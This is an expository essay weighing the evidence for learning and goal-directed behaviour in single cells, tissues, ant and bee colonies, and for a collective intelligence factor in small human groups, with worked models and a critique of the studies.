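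This could mean that the cells had learned to associate the weak tap with the strong one, or that strong taps make a cell contract at anything for a while. Giving the same number of weak and strong taps at unrelated times would distinguish the two explanations, but Refractor describes no such comparison. If the association is real, it would bear on Fred Adams's requirement that cognition involve representations that can be false, because a cell that contracts at a weak tap when no strong tap follows has in some sense made a mistake.

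### Memory in human kidney cells

People and other animals remember more when they spread their learning over several sessions than when they learn everything at once. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember* (2025) reports that nobody had seen this effect outside a nervous system until a New York University team found it in human cells in a dish.

In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (2024), Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues gave the cells an extra gene for luciferase, the enzyme that lets fireflies glow. CREB, a protein that neurons use to form long-term memories, switched this gene on. The team then exposed the cells to chemicals that mimic some of the effects of serotonin on sea slug neurons. Some cells got four three-minute pulses with ten-minute gaps, and others got a single twelve-minute pulse.

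A day later, the cells that had received spaced pulses were making significantly more luciferase. With one of the chemicals, a single three-minute pulse raised output by 29% over untreated cells, and four spaced pulses raised it by 391%. Two pulses given at the times of the first and last of the four had no lasting effect, so the number of pulses mattered, not just the time they spanned. Embryonic kidney cells gave the same result, so the effect did not depend on the first cell line's origin in a tumour of nerve-like tissue. Blocking CREB removed the advantage of spacing.

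The team ran at least eight independent experiments for each of the main comparisons, but it did not randomise the treatments, and the people timing the pulses knew which cells got which treatment. The larger problem is that, although the experiment shows that a kidney cell can keep a record of the timing of past signals, it doesn't show the cell using that record to solve anything. The output was light from a gene that researchers had inserted, and the cells did nothing better on the second day than on the first. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, the team's popular account on Springer Nature Communities, nevertheless calls non-neural cells "a lot smarter than we give them credit".

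### Does a chemical explanation rule out learning?

The usual objection to all of these cases is that they are only chemistry, and it has a solid basis. *Single cells are capable of learning*, from the Barcelona biomedical research park PRBB, describes computer models in which a simple network of reactions habituates because some of the reactions are fast and others slow. *Engineering Basal Cognition* sets out minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation (its opposite) and the advantage of spaced pulses. If a few molecules can do this, calling it "learning" may seem to add nothing.

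McMillen and Levin reply that brains are chemical too, so a close enough look at a person will also find only physics. The kidney cells strengthen this reply because the molecules involved in their different responses to spaced and massed pulses, CREB and its partner ERK, have similar roles in neurons. If a complete chemical explanation meant that the kidney cell had not learned, it would mean the same for the sea slug.

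The reply shows that learning can have a chemical mechanism, but not that every lasting chemical change is learning. A regular drinker's liver comes to break down alcohol faster, but nobody calls this learning. Like the habit in *Physarum*, such tolerance is specific to one substance and wears off, so the caffeine control and the recovery do not rule it out. Earlier work found that the slime mould absorbs and keeps the repellent, which would explain why a habit can pass between cells that merge. In the 2023 repeat of the experiment, however, the tube network changed from a branching tree to a mesh over the days of training, and disrupting the network afterwards disturbed the habit. If the stored chemical were the whole memory, rearranging the tubes should have made no difference.

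The best way to tell learning from tolerance is to see whether an organism can learn an arbitrary link between two events, one that neither its body chemistry nor its evolutionary history could have supplied. This is why the pairing experiment with *Stentor* matters and why a study of peas attracted so much attention.

### Peas, fans and light

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported associative learning in pea seedlings. They grew each seedling at the base of a Y-shaped maze and trained it for three days, using the breeze from a fan to signal where light would come from. For some seedlings the light came from the same arm as the breeze, and for others from the opposite arm. Then the team ran the fan without the light. Seedlings normally grow towards the place where light last shone, but most of the trained ones grew into the arm where the breeze signalled that light would appear.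 This was a demanding test because the supposed memory had to overcome a strong natural tendency.

Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and analysed the results without knowing how each plant had been trained. The fan had no reliable effect. Gagliano's team replied the same year that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning, and Markel rejected the criticism. If the effect is that sensitive to the set-up, it may still exist, but those who say it does have to demonstrate it. One positive result from the original laboratory and one larger, blinded, failed replication do not establish that peas learn by association.

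Other work on plants since then concerns anticipation, which can be mistaken for learning. Sims cites a 2021 study by Ceccarini and colleagues and describes an earlier experiment with potatoes. Tiny worms that prey on the Colorado potato beetle cause the dying beetles to give off a scent, and potato plants exposed to it prepare their defences before any beetle bites them. The plant uses information about a threat that has not yet arrived, so this is cognition in the broad sense. But natural selection could have built in the link between scent and beetle, and a plant that responds correctly on its first exposure has not learned to do so.

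### Do tissues have goals?

Michael Levin and his colleagues claim that groups of cells pursue anatomical goals. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a set point that a system expends effort to get closer to. The system need not be aware of the goal. For example, a salamander that loses its fingers regrows the right number and then stops.

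The best evidence comes from cases in which cells reach a normal result by an abnormal route. When researchers scramble the positions of a tadpole's facial organs, the organs move along unusual paths and usually still end up as a normal frog's face. McMillen and Levin also describe an experiment in which a tail grafted onto the side of an amphibian slowly turns into a limb. The cells at the tip of the tail become toes even though their immediate surroundings are normal for tail-tip cells, so the change must depend on the layout of the whole body.

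Levin thinks that electricity carries much of this information. Cells keep a voltage across their membranes and pass charged particles to their neighbours, which links them into networks a little like those of neurons, but slower. Changing the ion channels in an embryo's cells can make the tissue grow several extra eyes of normal size instead of one giant eye. In IAI TV's *Michael Levin*, he says his group has used such signals to regrow limbs and repair birth defects in animals, but not yet in patients.

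A developmental biologist could accept all these observations and still avoid the word "goal", explaining instead that signals from the flank reach the grafted tail and switch on the genes for a limb, which then develops. Levin would again judge the word by its usefulness, and helping researchers repair birth defects would be a practical use. Usefulness gives weaker support to his further suggestion that biologists should take seriously the idea that such systems have minds, since it is also useful to describe a thermostat as having a goal.

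Pio-Lopez and colleagues tried to show how large goals could arise from small ones. They simulated a grid of cells that each need energy to survive, with a small artificial neural network in each cell controlling what it passes to its neighbours. The simulated tissue had to form three stripes in the order of the French flag, a standard problem in developmental biology. After many generations of simulated evolution, it did so, and it also recovered from disturbance, although the evolutionary process had not rewarded recovery. Long after it had settled, the tissue sometimes rearranged itself suddenly. The team then looked for the same behaviour in regenerating flatworms and found something very similar.

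Although the recovery was a surprise, the simulation is weaker evidence that goals emerge by themselves than it looks. The programmers chose the flag as the target and supplied energy according to how closely the tissue matched it. They also gave each cell's network eleven inputs, one of which was the gap between the size of the cell's stripe and the target size.

To make xenobots, researchers take skin cells from early frog embryos without altering their genes. The cells form small balls that swim by beating tiny hairs and respond to sound, which Levin says frog embryos do not. When researchers scatter loose cells in the water, xenobots push them into piles, and the piles become new xenobots that do the same. Levin stresses that no ancestor of theirs was selected for being a good xenobot. This shows that cells can do more than their usual role in the body reveals. It is less clear that a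 xenobot is trying to do anything, because a ball covered in beating hairs will move and sweep up loose cells as it goes. To test whether piling up cells is a goal, an experimenter would have to block the xenobots' way or scatter a half-finished pile and see whether they compensated.

### Which tests they pass

| Case | Goal test | Learning test | Generality test | Gain test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
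| *Physarum* | yes, on the U-shaped trap | yes, if tolerance counts | weak | does not apply to one cell | yes |
| *Stentor* | probably, unless dose explains the sequence | yes for habituation, unconfirmed for association | weak | does not apply to one cell | yes |
| Human kidney cells | not tested | memory, but no better performance | not tested | not tested | partly, since researchers added the output |
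| Peas | not tested by the fan experiment | not established | not established | not tested | yes, if the effect is real |
| Regenerating tissue | yes | arguable, as in the barium flatworms | some | yes, since no cell can build a face | yes in animals, doubtful in the simulation |
| Xenobots | not shown | not shown | new behaviour, but no clear problem solved | probably | mostly |

The evidence in the generality column is weak for two reasons. First, evolution may have given *Stentor* a general response to anything noxious. Sims objects that the cell never meets plastic beads or sodium azide in a pond, so these experiments reveal little about what its avoidance sequence is for. Unnatural stimuli are useful for testing generality, as barium was with the flatworms, but they don't exclude an evolved general response. Second, the habituation controls showed no transfer of learning between repellents.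 A slime mould that had got used to quinine still shrank from caffeine, which helped to rule out fatigue but also meant that five days of experience with quinine had given it no advantage with caffeine.

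## Are insect colonies more intelligent than single insects?

A single cell cannot attempt to build a face, so tissue passes the gain test almost by default. Insects allow a fairer comparison. An ant has her own brain and can look for a nest or drag food home alone, so experimenters can sometimes give one ant and a whole colony the same problem. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues point out in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025) that such problems are rare, because groups and their members usually face different ones. Two kinds have worked well in the laboratory: choosing a nest and moving a large load.

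### How rock ants choose a nest

Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) live in small cavities, in colonies of around a hundred workers. If a researcher lifts the lid off their nest, scouts go out to search for a new one. A scout who finds a cavity inspects features such as its size, its darkness and the width of its entrance. She may reject it and keep searching, or accept it and go back to lead a nestmate there, a slow procedure called tandem running. The nestmate makes her own assessment and may start recruiting too. When the number of ants at the site reaches a threshold, the quorum, the recruiters stop leading nestmates and start carrying the queen, the young and the remaining workers, which is much faster.

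In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) showed that an ant colony can choose the better of two nest sites without two mechanisms biologists had proposed. One was that ants that visit both sites compare them, and the other was that ants hesitate longer before recruiting to a poor site. Each ant in their model has a fixed standard and accepts any nest that seems to exceed it, though she sometimes misjudges. She does not remember nests she has already seen. With the values they chose, an average ant accepts a good nest on 76% of visits and a poor one on 24%.

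Suppose 100 scouts are searching and each visit is equally likely to be to a good nest or a poor one. On their first visits, 50 scouts reach the good nest and 38 accept it, while 50 reach the poor nest and 12 accept it. The 50 that rejected the nest they saw keep looking, and on their second visits 19 accept the good nest and 6 the poor one. By the time every scout has settled, about 76 support the good nest and 24 the poor one. Recruitment then widens the gap, because 76 ants bring in nestmates faster than 24 do, so the good nest will probably reach the quorum first.

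The model also reproduced the results of an experiment with a poor nest 30 cm from the old one and a good nest 120 cm away. Most ants that found the good nest first stayed with it, and many that found the poor one first moved on. An observer could easily mistake this behavior for a comparison of the two nests.

A rule that is sufficient may not be the rule ants use. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, therefore prevented individual ants from comparing nests. They glued a tiny radio tag to every worker in six colonies and fitted automatic doors to a good nest and a poor nest. Once an ant had entered one nest, the door of the other stayed shut for her. Colonies took a median of 38 minutes to decide, the same as when the doors opened for everyone. With the nests 45 cm apart, all three colonies chose the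 good one under both conditions. With the nests 10 cm apart, most colonies split between them under both conditions, probably because the doors separated leaders from followers.

Six colonies is a small sample. Even when the doors did not stop them, only 13 of 115 active ants entered both nests, which makes it even less likely that the colony's choice depends on ants that compare the two nests.

### Honeybees and the stop signal

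A honeybee swarm looking for a home also relies on scouts and a quorum, but its scouts recruit by dancing. The waggle dance indicates the direction and distance of a site, and a scout dances longer for a better one. Scouts from rival sites interrupt her with the stop signal, a butt and a short beep. According to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, one stop signal makes a dancer pause briefly and seldom ends her dance, but the effects of repeated signals add up.

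Models such as the one in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* describe this with two rate equations, one for each site:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \gamma_A U + \rho_A A U - \alpha_A A - \sigma A B$$

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \gamma_B U + \rho_B B U - \alpha_B B - \sigma A B$$

- $A$ and $B$ are the shares of scouts that support each site, and $U$ is the share that supports neither, so the three add up to 1.
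- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the rate at which uncommitted scouts discover a site and adopt it on their own.
- $\rho$ (rho) is the rate at which supporters win over uncommitted scouts by dancing.
- $\alpha$ (alpha) is the rate at which supporters lose interest.
- $\sigma$ (sigma) is the rate at which supporters of the two sites silence each other with stop signals.

Because scouts dance longer for a better site, its $\rho$ is higher and its $\alpha$ lower. Suppose there are 100 scouts and site A is better, with $\rho = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ per round, against 0.3 and 0.2 for site B. Both sites are equally easy to find ($\gamma = 0.05$), and $\sigma = 0.5$. In the first round, each site gains five supporters. In the second, each gains another 4.5 by discovery, but dancing recruits 2.7 more for A and only about 1.4 for B, and more of B's supporters lose interest.

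| After round | Support site A (better) | Support site B | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 4 | 27 | 16 | 57 |
| 7 | 47 | 13 | 40 |
| 10 | 63 | 7 | 30 |

Each bee responds only to her own site and to the bees she meets. In this run, support for site B peaks at about 16 scouts, so if the quorum is 20, only site A ever reaches it. If the quorum is 5, both sites reach it in the first round, and the swarm is equally likely to choose either. A lower quorum can therefore make a swarm decide faster but make more mistakes.

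Without stop signals, site A would do about as well, with 64 supporters after ten rounds, but 16 bees would still be dancing for site B. Stop signals matter most when two sites are equally good. Without them, both sites would keep the same number of supporters indefinitely. Stop signals return equal numbers of bees from both camps to the uncommitted pool. The larger camp recruits from that pool faster, so a small chance lead can grow into a majority.

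This happens only if the signals are frequent enough. In a simple version of the model, a site of value $v$ has discovery and recruitment rates of $v$ and an abandonment rate of $1/v$. The tie breaks only when $\sigma$ is greater than $4v^3/(v^2-1)^2$, which is about 3.6 for two mediocre sites ($v = 2$) and 1.1 for two good ones ($v = 4$). A swarm with $\sigma = 2$ would settle on one of the good sites but stay evenly divided between the mediocre ones, which leaves time for a scout to find something better. So the swarm's behaviour depends on how good the sites are, as well as on which is better.

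### Colonies against lone ants

A colony can choose well without comparing options, but its members might choose just as well alone. To test this, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt, then at Arizona State University, gave isolated workers and whole colonies of a related species, *Temnothorax rugatulus*, the same choices between nests.

Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, studied choice overload, the tendency to choose worse when there are more options. Lone ants usually picked the better of two nests. According to Science News, when they had eight nests to choose from, four good and four poor, they picked a good one only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Colonies did as well with eight nests as with two. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two nests, so no ant had to keep track of many.

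Another experiment used decoys. Ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances, which are easier to defend. Suppose one nest is dark but has a wide entrance, while another is bright but has a narrow one. The experimenter adds a third nest, the decoy, that is clearly worse than one of these but not clearly worse than the other. A consistent chooser would ignore the decoy, but people and other animals often shift towards the nest that is clearly better than it. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how Pratt and his student Susan Edwards tested whole colonies of acorn ants, *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, with two such nests. In later work comparing colonies with individuals, decoys swayed lone ants, while colonies largely resisted them (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative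 options by colonies and individuals*).

This is likely because a decoy works by contrast, and an ant that has seen only one nest has nothing to compare it with. In the simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, a third, inferior option changed the choices of some individual units but not the group's choice.

Colonies do not always choose better than single ants. In 2013 Sasaki, Pratt and others varied the difference in brightness between two nests. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. Positive feedback explains both results. Recruitment combines many ants' slight preferences, which helps when each ant can barely tell the nests apart. But if the first few recruiters happen to favour the worse nest, recruitment can commit the colony to it before other ants correct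 the mistake, whereas a lone ant that has seen both nests would easily notice a large difference.

Colonies were also no more accurate than lone ants in the 2018 experiment, which offered one good nest and one poor one. Lone ants ended up in the poor nest in about 16% of trials and colonies in about 18%. Lone ants took longer to settle when they had two nests to choose from than when they had one, which suggests that they were comparing them, but colonies settled faster with two. Sasaki and colleagues explain the colonies' result as a race between separate groups of scouts, in which adding another group can only make the race end sooner. Both timing differences were only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04).

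The advantage of a colony therefore depends on the problem. Colonies did better than single ants when there were many options or the differences were hard to see, but no better, or worse, when a careful ant could do the job alone.

### Ants, people and a T-shaped load

Physicist Ofer Feinerman's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, which includes Dreyer, designed a puzzle that works at almost any size. Solvers have to move a T-shaped load through a box with three chambers, separated by two walls that each have one narrow slit. The load gets through only by an indirect sequence of turns, and the obvious move of pushing the long end of the T in first does not work.

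The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) tested single ants, groups of about seven and groups of about 80 on the puzzle, along with single people, groups of six to nine and groups of 26. Each had a version of the puzzle to match its size. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, *Paratrechina longicornis*, which are about 3 mm long and often carry large food items together. The researchers made their load smell of food, and the nest lay beyond the second slit. The people's load had wheels, and handles that measured how hard each person pulled.

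In some trials the members of human groups could not speak or gesture, and surgical masks and sunglasses hid their faces. They could communicate only through the load, much as the ants do. Crazy ants also use scent, but it is practically useless in this puzzle. Marco Giancotti, who quotes the paper at length in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, gives these approximate success rates:

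| Solver | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | half solved it eventually |
| About 80 ants | all solved it eventually |
| One person | 60% solved it in fewer than 13 attempts |
| People in a group, no talking | 17% in fewer than 13 attempts |
| People in a group, talking | 75% in fewer than 13 attempts |

The percentages are not comparable across species because the measures for ants and people differ. People did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. Ants did much better in larger groups, while people who could not talk did worse.

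To find out how the ants did it, the researchers built a simulation in which each ant follows a simple rule. For about ten seconds after grabbing the load, she pulls towards the nest. After that she mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving, and this tendency is stronger in larger groups. One newcomer among 80 ants can't easily turn the load, so the load keeps its direction. When it hits a wall, it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. Small groups constantly change direction, wander and get stuck in dead ends.

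Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term collective memory. The way the ants pull together preserves the load's direction, though no single ant remembers it. Czaczkes (2025), in the outside commentary *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*, calls the finding "extremely exciting". Momentum does not explain the persistence, as it would for a rolling ball, because at this scale friction stops a load almost as soon as the ants stop pulling. The load keeps moving only because the ants continually respond to one another. The Weizmann Institute's description of the ants as "calculated and strategic" goes too far, since simulated ants with no plan behaved in much the same way.

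Silent human groups also followed the first movement. The people who pulled first effectively held a majority vote, and everyone else quickly went along with the result. The vote tended to favour the most obvious move, which is usually wrong in this puzzle. People at the edge of a large load cannot see the whole layout, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that they also back whatever they expect the others to choose. Groups that could talk were slower because they spent tens of seconds discussing each attempt. They did slightly better than people working alone but, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, did not match their best member. These results come from one puzzle, so they do not show that human groups in general add little.

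### Whose competence is it?

The same species solves a messier problem in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues, 2020). Ants had to carry a ring 2 cm across through small cubes scattered at random over a 70 cm by 50 cm board. Single ants could slip through gaps that were too narrow for the ring. The ants still solved some boards with 55% of the area blocked to the ring. Above about 60%, the number of boards that have any solution falls sharply.

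When the ring got stuck in a trap, the group spent more time moving away from the nest, the kind of detour that James's frog made. A simulated ring that drifted towards the nest with random jostling did much worse, but it did almost as well as the ants when given information about gaps up to 10 cm away. Ants that aren't holding the ring spread out about that far around it when it is stuck, then come back, grab it and pull it towards routes they have found. One such ant can steer the whole group for up to 10 cm.

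Much of the navigation therefore happens in individual ants' brains. Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that collective motion rolls the load past isolated stones, but individual ants free the group from dead ends. The group still doesn't fail the ownership test, because no particular ant is in charge, and an ant that leads at one moment is following ten seconds later. But crazy ants do differ from house-hunting ants, among which no single ant makes the choice between nests.

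Another behaviour of crazy ants looks more like planning. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman, 2025) reports that some ants remove small debris from the path ahead of a moving load, which shortens its journey. These ants need not have encountered the load, so an ant that responds to signs of transport nearby might know nothing about it, even though the colony behaves as though it anticipates the load's arrival.

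### Limits of the comparison

Sasaki and colleagues warn that ant workers rarely make decisions away from their colony and did not evolve to do well alone. A lone ant that fails to move a load may lack motivation or the usual signals from her sisters, and she might do better if experimenters could supply those signals without helping her. This problem matters less for nest choice, because lone ants choose well between two nests.

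The gain test also requires a comparison with the best member, but these experiments mostly describe typical ones. Ants differ in how they choose a nest. In the experiment with the doors, Robinson and colleagues had usable records for 38 ants over two moves. Of the 11 that visited, or tried to visit, both nests the first time, 6 did so again, compared with 5 of the other 27. These choosier ants might outperform an average nestmate if tested alone. With crazy ants and the T, the gap between group and single ant is so large that this matters less.

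It is sometimes unclear which choice is correct. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, had ten colonies choose between nests that differed in brightness, cavity height and entrance width. They defined the better nest by the preferences found in earlier experiments. Colonies chose it more often when the nests differed in more ways, but mostly because those pairs included a difference in brightness. When only height differed, colonies tended to prefer the supposedly worse nest, which may reflect a change in preference rather than a mistake.

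Ant groups have also been tested on few kinds of problems. A final report on Feinerman's project, also on CORDIS, calls them "very general problem-solvers", but the project's main puzzles were choosing between two routes, crossing a labyrinth, clearing pebbles and moving the T, all versions of getting a load home. The Weizmann Institute group also filmed weaver ants linking their bodies into "living tools" to pull leaves together into nests, but this shows only that a different species is good at a different evolved task. A colony of house-hunting ants that could solve the T puzzle would be better evidence of generality.

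| Test | Choosing a nest | Moving a load |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | yes, since colonies still found the good nest when doors limited each ant to one | yes, including moves away from the nest |
| Learning | yes | a memory of direction, but no shown improvement with practice |
| Generality | weak | some, since each labyrinth was new, but always the same kind of task |
| Gain | with many nests or small differences, not with easy choices | large |
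| Ownership | yes | yes, though single ants supply much of the route-finding |

The evidence for learning comes from earlier work that Chan and colleagues cite. After a series of choices between nests that differed in only one feature, colonies relied more on that feature in later choices. Individual scouts may have learned what to look for, or the mix of active scouts may have changed without any ant altering her standards. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by tagging the scouts, testing each one before and after the training, and then removing the experienced ones to see whether the colony's new preference persisted.

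## Do small human groups have an intelligence of their own?

Unlike ant colonies, small groups of people will attempt almost any task, so researchers can test whether groups that do well at one task tend to do well at others, as Spearman found that individuals do. In 2010 a team led by Anita Woolley of Carnegie Mellon University reported that they do. The team called the statistical factor behind this tendency c, by analogy with g, and found that it had little to do with how intelligent the members were. Psychologists have argued about the finding ever since, largely over what a factor is and how to extract one from a table of scores.

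### From scores to a factor

Suppose 40 groups each attempt five tasks. An analyst rescales the scores so that each task has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 5, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of tasks. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tasks rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that a group's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. That sum is the first factor, and each group's value on it is its c score.

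If every pair of tasks has the same correlation, the share of the variance that the first factor captures is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

- $k$ is the number of tasks.
- $r$ is the correlation between any two of them.

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, the share is (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or about 42%. Even five unrelated tasks would give 20%, because the factor can always capture one task's worth of variance. A correlation of 0.28 is modest, since it means a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its score on another.

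### The 2010 experiments

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 40 groups of three people up to five hours of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and a negotiation over limited resources. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28. In a factor analysis, the first factor explained 43% of the variance and the second 18%. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44%. Both results for the first factor fall within the 30–50% it usually explains on individual IQ tests. All figures are approximate.

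The 43% is an average over very different tasks. Squaring each task's correlation with c gives the share of the variation in that task that c explains:

| Task in the first study | Correlation with c | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Visual (matrix) puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing as a group | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

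Part of each correlation is automatic, because every task counts towards c. Even so, a group's c score correlated strongly with how well it handled puzzles and only weakly with how many ideas it had.

More surprisingly, c correlated only weakly with members' IQ across both studies, at 0.15 with the group's average and 0.19 with its highest scorer's. At the end of the first study, each group played draughts against a computer. How well it played correlated at 0.52 with its c score but at 0.18 with its average IQ, which was too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The final task in the second study was to design and build a model house under strict rules. IQ predicted how well 63 people did this alone, but a group's average IQ did not significantly predict how well the group did it.

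Groups scored higher on c when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction made no clear difference. A follow-up, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found c again in groups that communicated only by text. The eyes test predicted c just as well in those groups, although members could not see each other's faces, so it presumably measures something broader than reading expressions.

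### Is c just the members' intelligence?

In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies of 106 groups in Britain and India. They also found a single factor, but concluded that the members' average IQ "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences" (quoted in Rowe, Hattie and Munro's *High-performing teams*, 2024). If so, c largely reflects the members' own g. Bates and Gupta also tested the effects of women, turn-taking and empathy. None of these determined how well a group did, according to Thingfinder's *Want a smart team?* (2017), a blog post on their abstract.

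Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six earlier samples and doubted that there was much of a general factor. It accounted for little of the variation in many of the tasks, as the brainstorming figure above illustrates. They also suggested two ways the correlations could arise without any group ability. A few bored groups that make little effort will do badly on every task, which makes scores correlate across tasks. The same people also attempt every task, so their individual abilities affect all the scores. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Crede said that group performance depends on several things, such as leadership and communication, and is too complex for one general factor to predict.

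Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data did not support either explanation. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then provided the largest body of evidence for c, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The factor explained 44% of the variance on average, and c predicted performance on a range of separate tasks. How well a group worked together was the strongest predictor of c. The members' individual skill came second, ahead of the make-up of the group, so ability played a larger part than it had in 2010. However, all 22 studies came from the same team, which included Woolley, and used its own online battery of tasks.

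Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) drew on a wider range of studies in *g versus c* and were much less confident. They found that c correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks, and members' average IQ at 0.06. They warned against taking this as evidence in favour of c. The 0.06 comes from only five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others) had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance, about the same as c's. All but one of the eight samples behind the 0.26 came from Woolley and her collaborators. Their attempts to reproduce the factor had all succeeded, but every independent attempt had at least partly failed.

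The next independent study, published by Rowe and colleagues in 2024, tested only 85 students in 29 groups. The tasks included vocabulary questions, visual puzzles, and memory questions about a short film. A two-factor model fitted the results better than the alternatives, including a single factor, but still fitted poorly by the usual standards. The two factors resembled a distinction psychologists already draw within individuals, between fluid intelligence, for solving unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, for using what one has learned. Neither factor predicted how well a group ranked equipment for surviving on the Moon. Turn-taking, the eyes test and the proportion of women had no significant relationship with performance.

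Woolley and her collaborators have since revised their account. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) proposes a hierarchy of three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model works best for established groups. The paper uses the same 22 studies and 1,356 groups as the 2021 analysis, so it adds no new evidence that c exists, but it suggests that a single number leaves out much of what the groups were doing.

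### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that the studies gave groups different tasks. Woolley's team chose tasks to cover several ways of working together, such as generating ideas, choosing and negotiating. Bates and Gupta took theirs from IQ tests, so it is unsurprising that IQ predicted the scores. In the 2024 study, members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with their group's score on visual puzzles of the kind IQ tests use, but at only 0.24 with its score on the whole battery. Another review, which Rowe and colleagues discuss, found a single factor on well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, but several on open-ended ones, such as planning and creative work.

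The choice of tasks cannot be the whole explanation. In the first 2010 study, the IQ test consisted of visual puzzles too, and the members' average score on it correlated at just 0.19 with their group's score on visual puzzles. The only apparent reason this figure was 0.19 in one laboratory and 0.69 in another is that the samples were very small, at 40 and 29 groups. The margins of error are so wide that a true correlation of about 0.45 could just about have produced both results.

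Small samples also weaken the evidence from the failures. If c's true correlation with later performance is 0.26, a study of 40 groups has a 37% chance of detecting it, by the 2021 review's calculations, and a study of 29 groups has a 28% chance. Rowe and colleagues planned their sample around the 2010 figure of 0.52, which was probably an overestimate. So the failure to find a link between c and the Moon exercise is weak evidence against c. Small studies should also often miss a correlation of this size, so when one team always succeeds, its results are weaker evidence for c than the number of successes suggests.

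The number of factors is also partly a matter of choice. Factor analysis can describe the same correlations in many mathematically equivalent ways, and a hierarchy with a general factor above narrower ones can fit much of what both sides report. Researchers who study individual intelligence largely settled on such hierarchies. An experiment by an independent team, with well over a hundred groups, that gave the same kinds of test to the members alone and to the groups would help more than another factor analysis. Any predictive power that c kept after controlling for the members' own scores would be better evidence of an ability of the group.

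### What a common factor would not show

If future work fully confirmed c, it would show that groups differ in a consistent way, with those that excel at one kind of task in the battery tending to excel at the others. This would support a claim to generality, at least across those kinds of task, but it would not show that groups do better than their members.

A general factor across tasks and a gain over the best member can each occur without the other. Suppose every group scored ten points less on every task than its best member would have scored alone, because the others distracted her. Groups with a brilliant member would come top at everything and groups without one would come bottom, so the analyst would find a strong general factor even though every group failed the gain test. Alternatively, each group might beat its best member by a wide margin on every task, but with margins that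 varied so haphazardly between tasks that no common factor appeared.

*Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) treats research on c and research on "synergy" as separate traditions. A group shows weak synergy when it outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best member. A c factor can exist without either. The tasks used to measure c also put no obstacles in the groups' way, so high scores do not directly show whether a group passes the goal test.

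### Combining guesses without discussion

Averaging is the simplest form of aggregation. Say a jar contains 100 sweets, and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150. The average guess is 105, which is off by 5, while the two best guessers are each off by 10. The overestimates and underestimates have largely cancelled out. This is the wisdom of crowds, and a simple identity governs it:

$$(\text{error of the average})^2 = \text{average squared error} - \text{variance of the guesses}$$

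The four squared errors are 900, 100, 100 and 2,500, which average 900. Subtracting the variance of the guesses, 875, leaves 25, the square of the average guess's error of 5.

Now suppose that the jar's thick glass makes everybody guess too high, at 120, 130, 140 and 150. The average is 135, off by 35, while the best guesser is off by only 20. The guesses vary much less than before (a variance of 125) and are all too high, so averaging cancels little of the error. By the identity, the average's squared error is never larger than a typical member's, but it can be larger than the best member's. Whether it is depends on whether people's mistakes differ, and they differ less if people copy each other or rely on the same misleading clue. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that in many real situations nobody can assume that judgements are independent.

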